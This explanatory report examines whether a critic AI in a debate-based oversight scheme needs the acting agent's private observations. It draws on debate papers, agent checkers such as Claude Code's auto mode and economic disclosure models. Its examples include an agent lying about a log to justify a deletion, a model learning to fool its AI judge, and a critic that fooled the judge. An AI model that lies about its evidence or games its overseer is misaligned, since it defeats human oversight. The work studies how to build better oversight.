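# Must an Opposing AI Debater See What the Acting Agent Saw?

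## What does it mean for a critic to lack the agent's observations?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AIs argue in front of a judge, who may be a human or another AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which both AIs receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge's instructions might be to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and a developer would train both AIs on the results of many such games. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that has to hold in each setting.

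An AI agent works through a task by issuing commands to software tools, reading the output and choosing the next command. Irving and colleagues proposed one debate per action for agents, since an agent must take each action before it can work out the next. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, and have the debaters argue over questions such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?"

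In the 2018 game, both AIs gave their own answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a format in which one AI proposes a solution and the other may agree or disagree with it. This format suits agents better because usually only one AI has done the work. In this report, the acting agent is the AI that takes or proposes actions, and the critic is the AI that earns its reward by showing the judge what is wrong with those actions. A checker is an AI that assesses an agent's work without any debate, for instance by approving or blocking its commands. Checkers already run in commercial products, so they provide useful evidence about what critics would face.

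Debate is normally used during training. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can then give its answer or take its action without a debate. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, however, every action in deployment still goes to debate, and the developer keeps retraining the models on the results so that their honesty does not drift. This difference affects what evidence is available, because during training the developer usually owns the machines the agent works on and can copy everything that happens there, whereas in deployment the files often belong to somebody else.

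### The deleted table

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete any database tables that nobody uses. The agent deletes one and reports that it read a log of recent queries and found that the table was unused. The server overwrites old logs on a schedule to save space, and this one is gone by the time the debate starts. The critic must argue about whether the deletion was right using the delete command and the agent's report, without seeing the log.

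The critic's evidence is consistent with very different histories. The log may have contained no queries against the table, in which case the agent behaved well. It may have contained queries from a monthly billing program, in which case the agent lied. Or the agent may have read only the last two hundred lines and taken them for the whole log, or never opened the log at all. The critic can object that the agent offers no proof, but it could make the same objection to an honest agent, so the objection doesn't help the judge tell these histories apart.

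An observation is whatever the environment returns to the agent, and the relevant one here is the text of the log. It is a private observation if the agent received it and the critic did not. A trajectory is the ordered record of a task. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating AI judges of agents, defines it as the combined list of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

A similar problem arises in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent. In its "auto mode", a second model checks riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool outputs. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent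 names "job abc123" and the user never did, the checker cannot tell whether the agent got the identifier from a query's output or made it up.

Anthropic accepts that drawback because tool outputs are where an outsider can plant text meant to make an AI follow the outsider's instructions (prompt injection), and a checker that never reads them is hard to attack in this way. Anthropic adds that the checker rarely needs them. If an agent sends a file of passwords to an unknown website, the action is wrong whatever the agent had read. This is a fair point, and it limits the problem to actions whose rightness depends on a fact in the environment. The deleted table is one of those. The company authorised the deletion only if the table was unused, so whether the agent acted rightly depends on what the log showed.

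### The judge's gap and the critic's gap

Debate experiments often hide information, but typically from the judge rather than from a debater. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, both debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the four or six pixels that they chose to reveal. The researchers wanted to study AIs more capable than their judge but had few to work with, so they gave the debaters extra knowledge as a substitute for extra ability. Later experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, for the same reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) follows earlier researchers in treating extra knowledge as an imperfect substitute, since a real gap between people and very capable AIs would involve reasoning and creativity as well as facts.

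A critic that lacks the agent's observations is missing information that the opposing debater has. In the digit experiment, both debaters saw the whole picture, and neither could lie about a pixel. If the researchers had hidden the picture from one debater as well as from the judge, that debater would have known little more than the judge. With agents, this happens without anyone designing it, because one AI has been working in an environment and the other arrives afterwards.

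In the deleted-table case, neither the judge nor the critic has the log, but the two gaps call for different treatment. Debate exists to cope with the judge's gap. A judge cannot read ten thousand lines of log, so the debaters direct the judge to the one line that matters. Showing the judge everything would defeat that purpose, but the critic could see everything without taking up human attention, because it is an AI. Whether debate needs the critic to see everything is a separate question from how little the judge can see.

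### What a critic could receive

Giving the critic "what the agent saw" can mean several things. The simplest is giving it the raw observations, here the text of the log exactly as the tool returned it. A critic that receives every observation the agent received has full access. If the company had saved the log's text when the agent opened it, the rotation would not matter, and the critic could search for the table's name and show the judge a line. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a large body of material, provided that what they reveal cannot be a lie. They observe that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays covered. Evidence is verifiable if a debater can withhold it but cannot falsify it, because the judge can check it. A log that the agent retypes from memory is not verifiable, so someone or something other than the agent must keep the copy.

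The agent's reasoning is the text it generates for itself before it acts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results, and only the results are observations. A thought such as "no hits in the past week, good enough" would help the critic by revealing that the agent had searched a week and not a year, but it would still be the agent's own account of the log. The paper also notes that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, which leaves a trajectory with actions and no thoughts.

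One could also give the critic the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations from earlier steps, and expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The qualification matters because a critic that could tell from the activations that the agent had noticed the billing queries would know about the lie, but would have no evidence to show a judge who cannot read activations. If the agent had honestly misread the log, the critic would not find a lie in the activations.

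The final report is the least a critic could receive, apart from the command itself. It is part of the agent's narration, where the agent describes, explains or justifies its own work. In the example, the report is one sentence about the log, which gives the critic a claim to dispute but no evidence to use against it.

A critic with live access to the environment can make its own observations. It could search the company's code for programs that use the table, or restore a backup and check the date of the newest row, but it could not open the overwritten log. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared AI judges given the trajectory, read-only tools for inspecting the environment after the agent had finished, or both. In one case the damage was a deleted file. The judge with only the tools could not tell whether the file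 had been deleted or had never existed, but the judge with both the tools and the trajectory caught the deletion.

Setia and colleagues give an invented example of the opposite case. An agent emails a slide deck to a group, as the user asked, and the trajectory looks routine. The group's membership list, which appears nowhere in the trajectory, includes an address outside the company. A critic with live access can therefore see things that the agent never saw and miss things that the agent did see, so a developer has to decide on live access and full access separately.

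### How observations become private

A critic can lack relevant observations even when nobody hides them, because agents often delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the agent that called it. The sub-agent's transcript is stored in a separate file, which is subject to a cleanup period. Suppose a sub-agent read the query log and reported on it in one sentence. The acting agent would see only that sentence, and so would a critic with access to everything the acting agent observed. The critic would also need the sub-agent's transcript, before the cleanup removes it.

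Long tasks add another cause. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software around it shortens the record as the task goes on:

- Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing the oldest tool results once the conversation passes a set length, and leaving placeholder text where they stood.
- AWS's *Compaction* has the model write a summary for its own later use. The default instruction to the model explains that the raw history may no longer be accessible and that the summary will replace it.
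- The evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute includes an option that removes tool results and reasoning from the message history.

If the agent read the log early in a long job, the log's text would be among the first removed when the agent's context was shortened. The agent might then defend the deletion in good faith from a summary it wrote. The critic could still be shown the full log if the developer had stored a complete copy elsewhere, but not if the developer had kept only the agent's current working context.

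Some information never reaches the agent. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that edited a file after seeing a clipped view, which left out a line that the correct repair changes. The next test failed. A critic with full access to the agent's observations would have seen the same clipped view, so the remedy here would be live access to the file. The missing line is not a private observation, because neither side had it, but a critic looking at the agent's confident edit may find it hard to tell whether the agent saw something the critic didn't or lacked the information too.

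Environments also change. A web page or a price can be different an hour later, and the log in the example disappeared on a routine schedule. The data centre that Buhl and colleagues imagine is an extreme case. It runs for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset it, and whatever the agent saw there is lost unless somebody recorded it. An inspection can also come too early. In one of the keylogging cases that Setia and colleagues studied, the judge inspected the machine before the harm had taken effect.

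Other observations are never recorded, partly to protect confidentiality. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a logging standard still in development, makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in fields and marks them as possibly sensitive. By default, software that follows the standard records none of the model's instructions, inputs or outputs, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who sees users' data. The company's records might then show that the agent called a log-reading tool but not what the tool returned. The standard also describes keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls, in which case the observation survives but the critic needs permission to read it.

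Even a record that includes every tool output can be too coarse. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The trajectory contains only the command that ran the script, not the files it read or the computers it contacted. If the agent had deleted the table through a cleanup script, the critic might be unable to tell whether the script read a log, or which one, and the agent might not know either.

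In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) reproduce several of these causes under controlled conditions. They take a finished trajectory and fold a series of operations into one higher-level action, put part of the work behind a sub-agent, or replace the early history with a marker. The agent's actions are the same in every version, so any systematic change in a checker's verdict must come from what the checker could see. This makes it possible to measure the errors that a missing record causes.

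Finally, developers withhold observations on purpose, as Anthropic does with the checker in Claude Code. The company has since given that checker some facts about the environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker now sees the current status of a project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, so it has some idea of what the command would destroy. A comparable arrangement for the deleted table would get the time a program last read the table from the database itself, and show it to the critic before the agent could delete anything.

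## Why does debate rely on an opponent who sees the same evidence?

In the 2018 proposal, both AIs receive the question and any context it needs. Irving and colleagues give the example "Should we interview Eve?", with Eve's résumé and links to past work as context. They also want the debaters to be roughly equal in ability, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They expect this to be easy, because one trained network can play both sides. But two copies of a network are only evenly matched if they have the same information. A copy that has read the query log can lie about it to a copy that hasn't, and the second copy's intelligence is of limited help.

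The debate proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) still calls this the technique's fundamental assumption. To refute a lie about the log, a critic has to know it is false and have evidence to show the judge.

### Why an unanswered claim counts as true

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hasn't heard about beaches or the weather in February and doesn't need to, because the losing debater would have raised either point if it could have overturned the result.

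This is why debates can be short. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the judge follows a single path through it and trusts the debaters to have picked the path that matters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 that turned this trust into explicit rules. An argument counts as correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it, and the judge may take as true anything that both debaters accept.

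An opponent can help a judge check a claim that the judge lacks the time to check alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 1,024 numbers takes ten splits. Irving and colleagues prove that ideal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge with far less computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

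Bob needs no special access to play this game, because anyone with enough computing power can work out which numbers are prime, but no amount of computing will recover the text of a log. Suppose the log in the deleted-table case has 1,024 lines, one of which records a query from the billing program, and the agent claims that no line mentions the table. A critic who has the log can name that line, while a critic who doesn't must guess which half to challenge at each of the ten splits and will reach the line in one debate out of 1,024 on average. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar loss among debaters who have the evidence but lack the computing power to tell which half is wrong. Each time these debaters choose at random, they miss about half of the errors they could have caught.

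The honest agent also needs an informed critic. It cannot prove that the table is unused by showing the judge excerpts from the log, because the claim is about what the log does not contain. The easiest evidence for the judge to get is that a critic with an incentive to find a counterexample searched the whole log and found none.

Barnes and colleagues tried to avoid questions that can be answered only by observation. They had used one about the odd behaviour of slinky springs, and found that videos showed what happens but none of their debaters could explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that it has seen the evidence. Many disputes about agents are like this, because no deeper principle determines whether, for example, a log mentions a table.

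### The coin and the pixel

Suppose both debaters in Irving and colleagues' covered-coin example have seen the coin, but the judge never will. Alice says heads and Bob says tails. The liar can say everything the honest debater can, so the judge can do no better than guess. Even when both debaters see the same evidence, then, the judge needs some way to check what they claim to have seen.

If only Alice has seen the coin but Bob can ask the judge to uncover it, Bob doesn't need to have seen it himself. But if there are a thousand coins and he can have only one uncovered, he needs to know which coin Alice lied about. A critic's own view of the evidence matters most in the situation debate is meant for, where there is a lot of evidence and the judge can check only a little of it.

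In the cat-or-dog game, two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge does not. The debaters may say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and that pixel is guaranteed to be genuine.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says so, and adds that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't agree that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the surrounding pixels. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins.

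Irving and colleagues explain why one revealed pixel per debater is enough evidence. Alice can state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob knows, and he can win at once by revealing that pixel. If he reveals nothing, he in effect admits that she is telling the truth. The judge can therefore believe dozens of statements about colours without checking any of them.

Now suppose that Bob can't see the photograph, which shows a dog, and that Alice is lying. Bob can still use his one pixel on any statement she makes, but if she has described twenty pixels and lied about one, he has only a one in twenty chance of picking the lie. When Bob could see the photograph, the judge could infer from an unused pixel that Alice's colours were right. Now Bob may have left it unused because he didn't know where to look. The judge could refuse to believe any colour that Alice hasn't proved,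 but Alice has only one pixel too, so the judge would also reject true statements from an honest Alice.

Bob also can't make the reply about grass at the edge of the rectangle, because he doesn't know what is there. He doesn't know which animal to argue for, either. Irving and colleagues see an advantage in their design: nobody is forced to lie, since both debaters may give the same answer if they believe it. But a debater who can't see the photograph may defend the wrong animal without meaning to.

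The critic in the deleted-table case is worse off than the blindfolded Bob, because the server has overwritten the log and no one can reveal the evidence it held.

Both debaters could see the picture in the cat-or-dog game. Irving and colleagues played it informally, reporting no formal trials, and found it very hard to lie. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar a fair chance, but the honest player still tended to win.

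### What the digit experiment measured

The experiment with handwritten digits replaced all the people with software. The researchers trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. They then had an honest debater and a liar take turns revealing bright pixels. A search program chose the moves for both sides, trying 10,000 continuations for each move. The honest debater won if the judge rated the true digit more likely than the liar's.

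| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, if the liar can change its digit | After debate, if the liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when six pixels were shown and the liar had to commit to a false answer, even though the liar chose half of the pixels. Irving and colleagues' explanation is that a picture is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie.

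The result is good evidence that an informed opponent can counter a misleading selection of true facts. It is weaker evidence that an opponent can counter false reports, which the rules did not allow. The table also gives some reason to think that a critic with a poor view could help. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit in advance, and a critic can hold an agent to its claims without having seen what the agent saw.

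The liar won mostly by persuading the judge that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could see the dark gap where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't let it show that gap to the judge. It faced the same difficulty as the agent defending a claim about an empty log, which also needed to prove that something was absent.

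### The formal model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate mathematically as a game. A world *w* is drawn at random from a known distribution. Both debaters see *w* and the question, and each chooses an answer. They take turns making arguments, and then the judge runs one experiment that reveals something about *w*. The game is zero-sum, and the result is the answer given by the debater with the higher payoff. A debate design is good if this result is close to the truth whenever both debaters play as well as possible.

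The proofs about such games use a simple version in which the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a quantity that depends on those features. A debater can argue only by stating the value of one feature. Each debater makes *N* such arguments, and the judge can verify one feature per debate.

Kovařík and Carey then leave lies out of the analysis. They reason that if the opponent can point out a lie, the judge can test that feature and penalise the liar, so lying would be a losing move. This is reasonable when both debaters have seen *w*. A critic that has not seen *w* cannot tell the judge which feature to test, and a judge who tests one of ten statements at random will miss a single lie nine times out of ten.

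Their main positive result also depends on the shared view. If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the debate reaches the truth as long as one debater wants it to come out, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With a blind critic, only the agent can reveal anything, and a dishonest agent will leave out the features that count against it.

When the answer depends on even one feature more than *N*, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey's example is a claim that every condition on a list holds. A debater defending it has to reveal every condition, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. "No line of the log mentions the table" is such a claim, with one condition per line, so an honest agent would run out of turns long before proving it.

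The solution is to let debaters make broader claims and hold them to what they have said, which Kovařík and Carey think is probably critical to debate's success. The agent could then make its claim about the whole log in one sentence, and the critic would have to name a line that contradicts it or concede. But this saves time only if the critic can search the log for such a line.

They list debaters with imperfect observations as a natural extension of the model, and suggest that it would suit questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone would enjoy. A debate between an agent that sees the log and a critic that sees the report also fits this description. When both debaters know the world and hear every argument, debate resembles Go, where nothing is hidden, but private observations make it more like poker, so a debater can benefit from bluffing.

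A critic who sees the same evidence may still miss the flaw. Barnes and colleagues describe a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Beth Barnes argued both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, since it seemed to permit a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Buhl and colleagues call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Theorists have since worked on rules to stop such arguments from winning. One of the latest attempts, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), offers a protocol with guarantees that hold in the worst case. Since even an informed critic will miss some falsehoods, it is more useful to compare how often critics succeed with more evidence and with less.

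### How much a surviving claim is worth

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *q* be the share of an agent's claims that are true, and let *p* be the probability that the critic exposes a false one. Suppose that true claims always survive. The probability that a surviving claim is true is then

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims are true. If the critic exposes none of the false claims, all 1,000 survive and 80% of them are true, the same as without a debate. If it exposes half, 100 false claims survive alongside the 800 true ones, and 89% of the surviving claims are true. If it exposes 90%, only 20 false claims survive, and the share of true claims rises to 98%.

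In odds, the claims start at 4 to 1 in favour of being true, and surviving the critic multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − *p*). A critic that catches half of the lies raises them to 8 to 1, and one that catches nine in ten raises them to 40 to 1. Small gaps in evidence can therefore greatly weaken a good critic. If the critic cannot check a tenth of the false claims, the odds can improve at most tenfold, even if it catches every other lie.

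The formula treats every false claim as equally easy to expose. But an agent that knows what the critic can't see has a reason to lie about that, and *p* may be close to zero for those lies. Buhl and colleagues list faked experimental data among the ways an AI could sabotage research. A critic that read only the finished paper might notice suspicious statistics, but it could not check the numbers against the experiments that supposedly produced them.

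The formula also assumes that the critic never defeats a true claim, which is too generous. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier findings that AI critics sometimes invent problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report worse behaviour from a critic during training. They trained a model to solve maths problems and used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked early and then fell while its rewards kept rising. Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap between that peak and the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. But the critic also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of its visible criticism, the critic fooled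 the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

Let *f* be the probability that the critic defeats a true claim. The formula becomes

*q*(1 − *f*) / (*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)).

If *f* equals *p*, the answer is *q* again. A critic that wins half of its debates regardless of who is right gives the judge no information. A blind critic may be just as uninformative, because its complaints about missing proof apply equally to honest and dishonest agents.

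The same two numbers determine how strongly training rewards good behaviour. The agent wins with probability 1 − *f* if it deletes an unused table and reports truthfully, and with probability 1 − *p* if it deletes a table in use and lies about the log. Behaving well therefore raises its chance of winning by *p* − *f*, which is zero if the critic's success doesn't depend on the facts. The share of true claims, which the formula holds fixed, could then fall during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's encouraging result doesn't test for this danger, because a maths problem and its proposed solution give the critic everything it needs to find a mistake.

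### What a blind critic can still do

A critic that hasn't seen the agent's observations can still expose some lies. The agent may contradict itself, for instance by saying it searched the log after the deletion that the search was meant to justify. Its story may also conflict with facts that anyone can look up. If the agent says the log covered a full year, but the server keeps logs for thirty days according to the company's documentation, the critic can win without having read the log.

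The critic can also ask questions. Barnes and colleagues developed a form of cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice with its trapped air, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Under cross-examination, a debater can question copies of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot communicate, so if their answers differ, the questioner can show the judge the inconsistency. If they agree, the opponent is committed to that answer.

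In the case of the deleted table, the critic might ask several copies of the agent for the date of the log's first entry, or for the name of the program that appears most often. Copies of an agent that invented the search on the spot may well disagree. But if the agent had worked out the details of its story before it was copied, every copy could repeat them, and the critic could not tell a consistent invention from a memory. An honest agent could also fail the test if software had already cleared the log from its working context, since its copies might guess differently.

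Barnes and colleagues' theoretical case for cross-examination relies on the debaters being copies of each other that "know everything the other knows", so that the honest debater can predict the liar's answers and tell which part of the story those answers make false. It therefore doesn't cover a critic that has never seen the log either. Such a critic may get a clear and consistent answer about the log's contents and still not know whether to challenge it.

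## What can a debate settle when each side holds its own evidence?

A critic that hasn't seen the agent's observations may have evidence of its own. In the deleted-table case, the agent might have a saved copy of the query log, while the critic might have searched the company's code and found a billing program that mentions the table. Each side then knows something the other doesn't. Kovařík and Carey left debates of this kind for later work. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) analyses one version mathematically, and economists have studied similar disputes involving companies, litigants and news outlets since the 1980s.

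### Finding out who has more evidence

Heckett and Conitzer imagine a politician who wants to know whether 40 past increases in the minimum wage mostly helped or hurt productivity. The politician believes that 32 of them support one side and 8 the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one for a new increase and one against, do know. The politician has time to check four examples from each, and an economist who submits a false example loses at once. Both can easily find four true ones, so checking them doesn't help the politician work out which side has the 32.

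The politician can still learn something by preferring some examples for an arbitrary reason. If the politician gives more weight to examples from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have one, even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages.

In the general model, the judge knows which situations are possible, how likely each one is, and which arguments each debater would have in it. The judge announces a rule that sets each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then simultaneously make one argument each. The judge can check every argument, so neither debater can use one that the facts don't support. In the minimum-wage case, an argument is a set of four examples. A rule's error is the probability that the wrong debater wins when both play as well as they can.

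Suppose first that neither debater knows which arguments the other has. The judge can rank all the arguments either debater could have in one random order and award the debate to whoever plays the higher-ranked argument. Each debater's best strategy is then to play its highest-ranked argument, whatever the opponent has. If the rightful winner has *W* arguments and the rightful loser has *L*, the loser wins with probability *L*/(*W* + *L*). If the rightful winner has 10,000 arguments and the rightful loser has 100, the wrong side wins one debate in 101 on average.

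If the debaters do know each other's arguments, the judge can use a more accurate rule. The judge highlights a small random share of each debater's possible arguments, and a highlighted argument beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted arguments, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win, and announces the results. If neither debater plays a highlighted argument, a coin toss decides the debate.

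Suppose the rightful loser has two highlighted arguments and the rightful winner has forty. Each of the forty has a one in four chance of beating both of the loser's, so the chance that none does is 0.75 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 100,000. The rightful winner almost certainly has an argument that beats both, but it can't tell which one without knowing which two the opponent has.

Averaging over the number of arguments that happen to be highlighted gives these upper limits on the error:

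| Arguments available to each side | Random ranking | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 against 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.012% |
| 8 examples against 32, in sets of four | 0.19% | 0.0035% |

Asking for four examples at once helps a lot. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while the one with 8 can form only 70. If each gave a single example, random ranking would pick the wrong economist in 8 out of 40 cases.

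The gap between the table's columns doesn't prove that private information causes more errors, because the table compares only two rules and a better one for debaters with private information might exist. Heckett and Conitzer have stronger evidence from a game they designed to be difficult. The rightful winner has all *m* possible arguments, and the rightful loser has a random *n* of them. The loser can choose the argument it would play if it had all *m*, and it will have that argument with probability *n*/*m*. When it does, it can do as well as a debater with every argument, which wins half the time on average. No rule can therefore push the error below *n*/(2*m*).

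With 100 arguments against 10,000, the judge's minimum error is 0.5%. If the debaters in the same game knew each other's arguments, highlighting would reduce the error to 0.012% or less, which is under a fortieth of that minimum.

The advantage of shared knowledge grows with the imbalance between the sides. When the ratio of arguments doubles, the error from random ranking roughly halves. Heckett and Conitzer prove that with shared knowledge the error can fall faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the ratio, so each doubling eventually cuts it by more than any fixed factor. The ratio may need to be large first, because the simple formula in their proof still allows an error of about 20% at a ratio of 100. The much lower figures in the table depend on choosing the share of highlighted arguments carefully.

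Shared knowledge doesn't help much when the sides are nearly even. In an appendix, Heckett and Conitzer show that in some games with shared knowledge, every rule has an error of at least (2*n* − *m*)/2*m*, where the rightful winner has *m* arguments and the loser has *n*. With 150 arguments against 100, that means an error in at least one debate in six. They describe this limit as similar to the one for private information. But it drops to zero once the rightful winner has twice as many arguments as the loser, and beyond that point it no longer constrains the error.

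### When more arguments make the verdict worse

When the debaters know each other's arguments, giving the rightful winner more of them never increases the error. Heckett and Conitzer use rock-paper-scissors to show that it can when the arguments are private. The rightful loser has one of the three signs, chosen at random, and the rightful winner has the sign that beats it. The judge applies the usual rules, so the rightful winner always wins.

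If the rightful winner has all three signs, it can no longer work out the opponent's sign from its own. When it had only paper, it knew that it faced rock. With all three signs, every possible rule picks the wrong side at least one time in six. The error would return to zero if the rightful winner could see the opponent's sign.

A debater can thus use its evidence to learn about the opponent's evidence as well as to persuade the judge. Heckett and Conitzer point out that private arguments cause no extra error if each debater can work out the whole situation from its own arguments. A critic with the database's record of when programs last read the table might be able to infer what the log contains without opening it. A critic with a long list of general worries about deleting tables would know less about what the agent has, even though it could raise more points.

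The model fits agents and critics only loosely. It favours whoever has more arguments, but an agent that wrongly deleted a table may have thousands of harmless log lines to show, while the critic has one line from the billing program. The rules are also impractical for a human judge. In the minimum-wage case, the rule has to cover about 65 million possible sets of examples from each economist, and every pairing of them. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Finally, the debaters can only show evidence, whereas an agent's report consists mostly of claims about evidence it hasn't shown.

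### Rivals who know the same facts

Claims can increase what a judge learns from a little evidence. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, describes a model by Glazer and Rubinstein in which five issues each favour one of two debaters, and the judge wants to know who has the majority. Each debater can show the judge one issue that favours it. The best rule gives the wrong verdict in 3 of the 32 possible cases. The errors disappear if one debater may also list all the issues it claims are in its favour, and loses if the opponent disproves any of them. This works only if the opponent knows which item is false.

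In another of Lipman's examples, a judge has to set the compensation that a defendant owes a claimant. Both parties know the correct amount, which is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The claimant has no evidence, but the defendant can disprove any particular wrong amount. If the judge hears only from the defendant and gets two such proofs, as many as 998 amounts may remain possible. The judge can instead ask the claimant to name the amount and give the defendant one chance to refute it. The judge accepts the amount if the defendant can't refute it, and awards the minimum otherwise. The claimant's best move is then to tell the truth, so the judge learns the exact amount.

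The claimant is like an agent that reports what a log contained but can't prove it, and the defendant is like the critic. The defendant in this example knows more than it needs to, because it only has to find out whether the amount claimed is wrong and be able to prove it. A critic could do the same without having read the log beforehand if it could have any one claim checked against the log. If the critic couldn't check claims at all, every claim would stand, and the claimant would ask for 1,000.

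Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, generalise this approach. They show that a judge can reach full and correct conclusions even when the parties can prove surprisingly little, as long as the parties have conflicting interests, because someone will then want to correct any mistake. In the version Lipman describes, all the parties know the facts and have the same evidence. As in Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge believes each claim until someone refutes it. Some claims, however, need evidence from the start. If the log contains no queries against the table, nothing in it can disprove a critic's claim that one exists, so a critic who makes that claim must show the line that records it. An agent who says there were none doesn't have to show anything, so the rule protects the judge only if the critic can search the log.

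A related 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts covers parties who have verifiable evidence and all share the same information. As the economist Kamenica summarises it, the judge always learns the truth if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. An agent and a critic who share a log meet this condition, because the agent wants the judge to see the log if it is clean and the critic wants the judge to see it if it is damaging. If only the agent has the log and it is damaging, nobody who has seen it wants to show it to the judge.

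### What silence tells the judge

Even an agent with no informed rival may have to reveal bad evidence, because a judge can draw conclusions from its silence. If everyone knows that the agent has a copy of the log and could freely show it, a refusal suggests that the log is damaging. The same inference leads companies to disclose their results. The company with the best results discloses them, silence then suggests something worse than the best, so the company with the next-best results discloses too, and so on down. Economists call the resulting full disclosure "unravelling".

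Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold some information even when publishing it wouldn't harm the firm's earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove it.

Suppose 80% of an agent's deletions are right, and the agent still has a copy of the relevant log with probability *p*. It shows the copy if the copy supports it and otherwise says that it has none. When the agent shows nothing, the probability that the deletion was right is

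0.8(1 − *p*) / (0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2).

If the judge knows that no copy exists, silence is not evidence and the figure stays at 80%. If a copy exists half the time, the figure falls to 67%, and the judge may well still side with the agent. It falls to 29% if a copy exists nine times in ten, and to zero if the judge is certain that the agent has one.

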